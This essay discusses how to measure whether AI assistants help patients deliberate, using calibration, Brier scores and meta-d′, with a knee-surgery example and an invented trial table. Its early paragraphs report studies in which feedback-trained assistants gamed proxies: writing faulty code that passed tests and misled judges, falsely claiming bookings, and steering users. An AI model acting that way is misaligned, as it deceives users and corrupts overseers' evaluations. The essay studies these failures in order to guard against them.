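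The effect of such training depends on how heavily the reward is weighted. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test with real users in which developers added a reward for replies likely to receive a "love" reaction. These reactions rose by 9.7% with a moderate weight on the reward and by 28% with a heavy weight, but the heavily weighted model also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

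A knowledge test is also a proxy. If it always asks the same ten questions, an assistant can teach those ten answers and nothing else. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, trained models wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people usually tried. A fixed test about knee surgery might never mention kneeling, so Dennis could get full marks without learning about it.

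Filtering out bad conversations has a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant that learned to claim it had made bookings when it hadn't. After they removed the conversations that another model judged harmful, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for replies that agree with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. This requires detecting such agreement reliably, and Dennis never stated a false belief.

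Changing when people give their rating is more promising. A developer could follow Liang and colleagues and show Dennis a plausible account of the year after surgery before asking how clear he feels. He might have lasting pain in one account, and be back at work but unable to kneel in another. Drawing several accounts at random would make his rating depend less on any one of them. The simulation would still have to include his job, so someone would have to ask about it.

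Whatever goes into the reward, developers can reserve other measures for checking the finished assistant. They could ask users to name the main drawback of their choice, or have someone who knows the subject read the conversation for missing questions. The SURE test would be a poor check because it measures the same feelings as the DCS. The human judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues took no part in the training, but the models' outputs still misled them because the judges had the same weaknesses as the ratings used in training.

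A measure held back from training also loses its value if a company keeps revising its assistant until users do well on it, because the measure then becomes another target. Each version of the assistant would need new questions, preferably written by someone outside the company.

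## Can scoring the calibration of confidence replace asking how certain people feel?

The people who write new questions for each version of an assistant could also ask patients how sure they are of each answer. Suppose Dennis is 90% sure that serious complications are rare, and 90% sure that he will be able to kneel all day after the operation. He is right about complications and probably wrong about kneeling. The DCS would record only that he agrees he knows the risks, but checking his confidence against the facts would show that he is just as sure of the belief that is probably wrong.

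Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often a person is right. If Dennis is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers he is 70% sure of will be correct. A patient can be well calibrated without knowing much, as long as she realises how little she knows.

### A score that rewards honesty

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, combines confidence and correctness in one number. For each answer, researchers take the stated probability that it is right, subtract 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

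Suppose Dennis answers ten multiple-choice questions about knee replacement, gets six right, and says he is 90% sure of every answer. Each right answer adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 3.3, so his score, the average per question, is 0.33. If he had said 60% every time, each right answer would have added 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, for a score of 0.24. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between his stated confidence (0.9) and the share he got right (0.6).

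In general, if a person has a chance *p* of being right and states a confidence of *r*, then

expected score = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on what the person knows. The term (*r* − *p*)² is zero when *r* equals *p* and grows as the person overstates or understates their confidence. People therefore get the best expected score by stating the confidence they have.

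Squaring the gaps is essential. If researchers averaged the plain gaps instead, Dennis would score 0.48 by saying 60%, 0.42 by saying 90% and 0.40 by saying 100%, so he would get his best score by overstating his confidence.

### Why calibration is not enough

A patient who knows that she usually gets six questions in ten right could say 60% for every answer. She would be perfectly calibrated, but her ratings would give a nurse no idea which answers to correct. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how to split the Brier score so that this problem becomes visible:

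Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is the share of right answers multiplied by the share of wrong ones. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each level of confidence and the share of answers that were right at that level. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share right at each level and the share right overall, so it is high when a person's right and wrong answers tend to fall at different levels of confidence.

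The table shows four ways of rating ten answers, six of which are right. Uncertainty is 0.24 in every case. The last column gives the chance that a right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Confidence ratings | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Right answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 50% |
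| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 50% |
| 80% for five answers (four right), 40% for the others (two right) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 71% |
| 90% for every right answer, 80% for every wrong one | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 100% |

The bottom row is adapted from an example by Fleming and Lau. This person is badly overconfident and has a worse Brier score than someone who says 60% throughout, yet her ratings perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong ones. A nurse who noticed the pattern would know which answers to correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes a similar point about AI systems. Developers can often fix a system's calibration afterwards by rescaling its confidence scores, but rescaling can't help when the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

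Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The last column shows one measure of it, on which the ChatGPT users in the study by Fernandes and colleagues scored only 62%.

People who know more also tend to be better at telling which of their answers are right, so a difference in sensitivity may only reflect a difference in knowledge. Psychologists account for this by comparing two measures, d′ and meta-d′. The first measures how well someone tells two things apart, such as true statements from false ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would have produced the person's confidence ratings if she had judged her own answers as well as possible. If meta-d′ equals d′, her confidence makes full use of what she knows. If it is only 70% of d′, she loses 30% of that information when she rates her confidence. *Contested science* applied meta-d′ to how people interpret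 evidence on disputed scientific questions, and found that those with better insight were less likely to polarise.

Meta-d′ needs many questions of similar difficulty, each with two possible answers, which is a lot to ask of a patient. Even calibration is hard to measure in one person. Someone who is 80% sure of each of ten answers, and has an 80% chance of getting each one right, will still get six or fewer right about one time in eight and look overconfident. A ten-question test can compare groups of patients, but a doctor shouldn't use it to tell Dennis that he is overconfident.

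Asking people how well they judge their own knowledge would be simpler than scoring their calibration, but their answers may be misleading. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (Double, 2025) tested such self-ratings with 179 adults, who decided which of two boxes contained more dots, solved reasoning puzzles and, about four weeks later, rated statements such as "I tend to be accurate in my self-assessments". On the dot task, people who thought they monitored themselves well were more confident (a correlation of 0.30) but slightly less accurate. Their confidence also tended to separate right answers from wrong ones less well, with a correlation of −0.15 on the dot task and between −0.23 and −0.28 on the puzzles. Only 87 people rated their confidence on the puzzles.

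Double could calculate meta-d′ only for the dots task, where it had no clear relation to questionnaire scores. The questionnaire certainly did not identify the people with good insight, but these results don't justify concluding that people who claim good insight have worse insight than others.

The DCS has a related weakness. Fleming and Lau point out that a single overall rating can't show whether someone is confident about everything or blind to particular mistakes. The DCS item "I know the risks and side effects of each option" produces such a rating. Even if researchers compared Dennis's rating with his test result, they could not tell whether he doubted the answers he got wrong.

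### Confidence that comes from the AI

When users' confidence drifts towards an AI's, their calibration can get worse. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people each make 120 predictions about incomes, the first 40 alone, the next 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, and the last 40 alone again. Most participants were overconfident to begin with, and the shift towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. The shift was smaller when people found out immediately whether each prediction was right. Patients choosing an operation get no such feedback until long afterwards.

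*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an attempt to make good use of this tendency. In the experiment, 300 Americans without medical training looked at photographs of white blood cells and judged how likely each cell was to be a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They practised on 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw the predictions of an AI that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged cells with neither feedback nor AI.

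One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which understated the system's high accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%. The remaining group saw only the word "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the people who saw the AI's cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, roughly as if the typical gap between confidence and accuracy had narrowed from 25 percentage points to 20. But they did not clearly improve more than the other groups at telling the cells apart. All three groups classified about 3 or 4 percentage points more cells correctly than at the start. The people who saw the cautious probabilities had learned to be less certain in general, without learning which cells to be less certain about.

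Participants could also win $4, and a better Brier score in the final test gave them a higher chance of winning. Even so, two of the three groups remained as overconfident as before. Rewarding people for a good Brier score gives them a reason to report their confidence honestly, but it does not help them work out how confident they should be.

This experiment used one visual task in a single session, so nobody knows whether the improvement would last or carry over to medical facts. If it does carry over, an assistant could improve Dennis's Brier score just by sounding hesitant, without teaching him anything about knees. A researcher who reported only that score would mistake his new caution for knowledge. Also reporting resolution and the number of correct answers would show that neither had changed.

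A cautious tone would still help Dennis if it made him ask more questions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* adds that developers who tone down an AI's confidence for teaching should say so and keep the accurate figures available.

People given other AI advice have had only a little insight into whether their own answers were right. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports an average meta-d′ of 0.13 for people guided by an AI and 0.09 for people guided by humans. Both values are just above zero, the level at which confidence would be unrelated to whether a judgement was right.

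### Scoring a choice that has no answer key

If Joan is 60% sure that surgery is best for her, no later event will settle whether she was right. Researchers can only score her confidence in related claims that turn out to be true or false.

Beliefs about the options are the easiest to score, because the answers are already known. Researchers would learn more by scoring facts for and against the preferred option separately. Suppose five of Dennis's ten questions were about the benefits of surgery and five about its drawbacks. He answered all the benefit questions correctly but only one of the drawback questions, and was 90% sure of every answer. His Brier score is 0.01 for the benefits and 0.65 for the drawbacks, which average to his overall score of 0.33. The separate scores show which part of the decision he hasn't looked at.

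Researchers would have to draw the questions from a large pool, including some about the patient's own circumstances, to keep an assistant from teaching patients only what the test covers. Even then, a good score would not show that the patient had weighed the facts.

Forecasts make the score more relevant to the patient's own life. Before the operation, Dennis might say he is 95% sure that he will be kneeling at work a year later, while Ruth gives herself a 20% chance. If neither can kneel by then, he scores 0.90 and she scores 0.04. A single forecast proves little, since Dennis might recover unusually well, but patients like him would score badly on average.

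Forecasts have several drawbacks as a measure of deliberation. The result arrives a year too late to help the patient. Nobody can score Dennis's forecast for the option he rejected, because nobody finds out how he would have fared with another year of exercises. A patient can also score well without thinking about her own situation. In the Danish survey by Laigaard and colleagues, 86% of patients with a total knee replacement said they would have the operation again. If every patient had forecast an 86% chance of saying so, the group would have been perfectly calibrated, even though no forecast was specific to the patient who made it.

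An assistant could also influence whether some forecasts come true more easily than others. People tend to like an option more once they have chosen it, and an assistant that kept praising Dennis's decision could help make a forecast of satisfaction come true. Praise would probably do little for a forecast about kneeling, which a physiotherapist can check. Researchers should choose the forecasts themselves, since an assistant could otherwise steer patients towards ones that are easy to get right, such as surviving the operation.

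### Will the patient still want it after learning more?

A patient could also estimate how likely she is to make the same choice after learning more. Scoring this estimate comes closest to scoring the preference itself. There is evidence that people have some insight into how stable their choices are.

In *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*, Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017) studied choices that depend on what people like. In one experiment, 28 people chose between pairs of snacks, saw each pair twice, and reported their confidence. They were more likely to change their minds the second time if they had been less confident in their first choice. This effect was strongest in people whose confidence reports were most accurate in general. Confident choices were also more consistent, with fewer loops in which someone prefers crisps to chocolate, chocolate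 to nuts, and nuts to crisps.

*Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know* similarly reports that people's choices between two items were more consistent with their earlier ratings when they were more confident about how much they valued those items.

Confidence in a preference can therefore be informative even when there is no correct answer to score it against. Joan's doubt might correctly predict that she would answer differently next week. But people in the snack experiment learned nothing important between the two choices, and a stable choice may still be based on a false belief. Dennis would probably choose surgery twice in a row if nobody mentioned kneeling in between. A useful forecast would have to predict what he would choose after hearing the best case for exercises, and researchers would then have to let him hear it.

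An assistant could also make such a forecast come true by making the patient more stubborn. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, researchers altered a perceptual task so that people became slightly more confident without becoming more accurate. The more a person's confidence rose, the less often they tended to change their mind compared with before the alteration, with a correlation of −0.69. The correlation comes from only 28 people, and the task did not involve preferences.

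Confidence may affect decisions partly by changing where people look. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, people who could look at two images again before making a final decision spent longer on the one they had already chosen, particularly if they were confident. The longer they looked at it, the less likely they were to change their minds. If Dennis is confident in choosing surgery, he might similarly read more about it, find more reasons for it, and stick with his choice, as he had predicted.

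The Brier score, where lower is better, would reward patients for ignoring new information. Suppose that, after a persuasive conversation, 95% of patients stick with their choice whatever they hear, and every patient had forecast a 95% chance of doing so. In another group, after careful deliberation, 75% stick with theirs, and every patient had forecast 75%. Both groups are perfectly calibrated, but the persuaded patients score 0.05 and the careful ones 0.19, because the persuaded patients' behavior is easier to predict.

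Scoring calibration would not reveal the problem, because neither group has any calibration error. Researchers would have to check whether people changed their minds when they heard something that ought to matter to them.

### A trial with a persuasive assistant

Researchers could test which measures respond to persuasion by deliberately persuading people. The smallest such trial would compare a control group with a group that talks to a one-sided assistant. A third group, using a balanced assistant, would show whether a measure also responds to good support.

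1. People considering a knee replacement read the same short leaflet, which names the treatments but gives few details.
2. Researchers assign them at random. The control group spends 20 minutes with a longer, accurate leaflet. Another group spends the time with a reflection assistant that covers both options and asks about the person's life. The last group talks to an assistant that recommends surgery and mentions only true facts in its favour.
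3. Before telling anyone what they prefer, all participants fill in the first 12 items of the DCS. The knowledge test comes afterwards, because struggling with it could lower their confidence.
4. They answer questions about the benefits and drawbacks of both options and say how sure they are of each answer.

These invented results show what might happen if Dennis's evening is typical. The Brier scores are calculated as if everyone in a group had the same chance of being right on each question and stated the group's average confidence every time.

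| | Leaflet | Balanced assistant | One-sided assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average DCS score | 35 | 27 | 22 |
| Correct answers | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Average confidence | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Here the group that talked to the one-sided assistant has the best DCS score and the worst Brier score. Because the assistant was built to prevent deliberation, a score that improves in that group does not measure deliberation.

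The content of the knowledge test matters for the same reason. The one-sided assistant would teach people true facts about the benefits of surgery, so their scores would also improve on a test that covered only benefits. Scores on a good measure should improve with the balanced assistant but not with the one-sided one. A measure that stays flat in every group doesn't meet this standard either, since it may be insensitive.

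The trial would not have to be very large. If DCS scores have a standard deviation of 18, about 104 people in each of two groups would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points.

In one experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, the researchers secretly removed a key step from the AI's event-planning advice, which made the AI close to a one-sided assistant. The plans of people who took the advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for people who declined it. But only 15% of the advised plans included the missing step, compared with 30% of the others. A measure of overall completeness would have favoured the AI and hidden this gap. Participants chose whether to take the advice instead of being randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

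It would be wrong to let real patients choose an operation based on a one-sided conversation. Researchers could start with volunteers who imagine having a bad knee, although people may feel less conflict about an imaginary operation. With real patients, a clinician who does not know which group each patient was in would have to give all of them the missing facts, answer their questions and ask about their work before they decided.

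That safeguard would also provide a final measurement. After completing the questionnaires, participants could state their preference just before the clinician's conversation and again after it. If many people in the one-sided group moved away from surgery, their earlier certainty had depended on what the assistant left out. If the group still preferred surgery more often than the control group did after hearing the same facts, the assistant had probably made their preference harder to change as well as raising their confidence.
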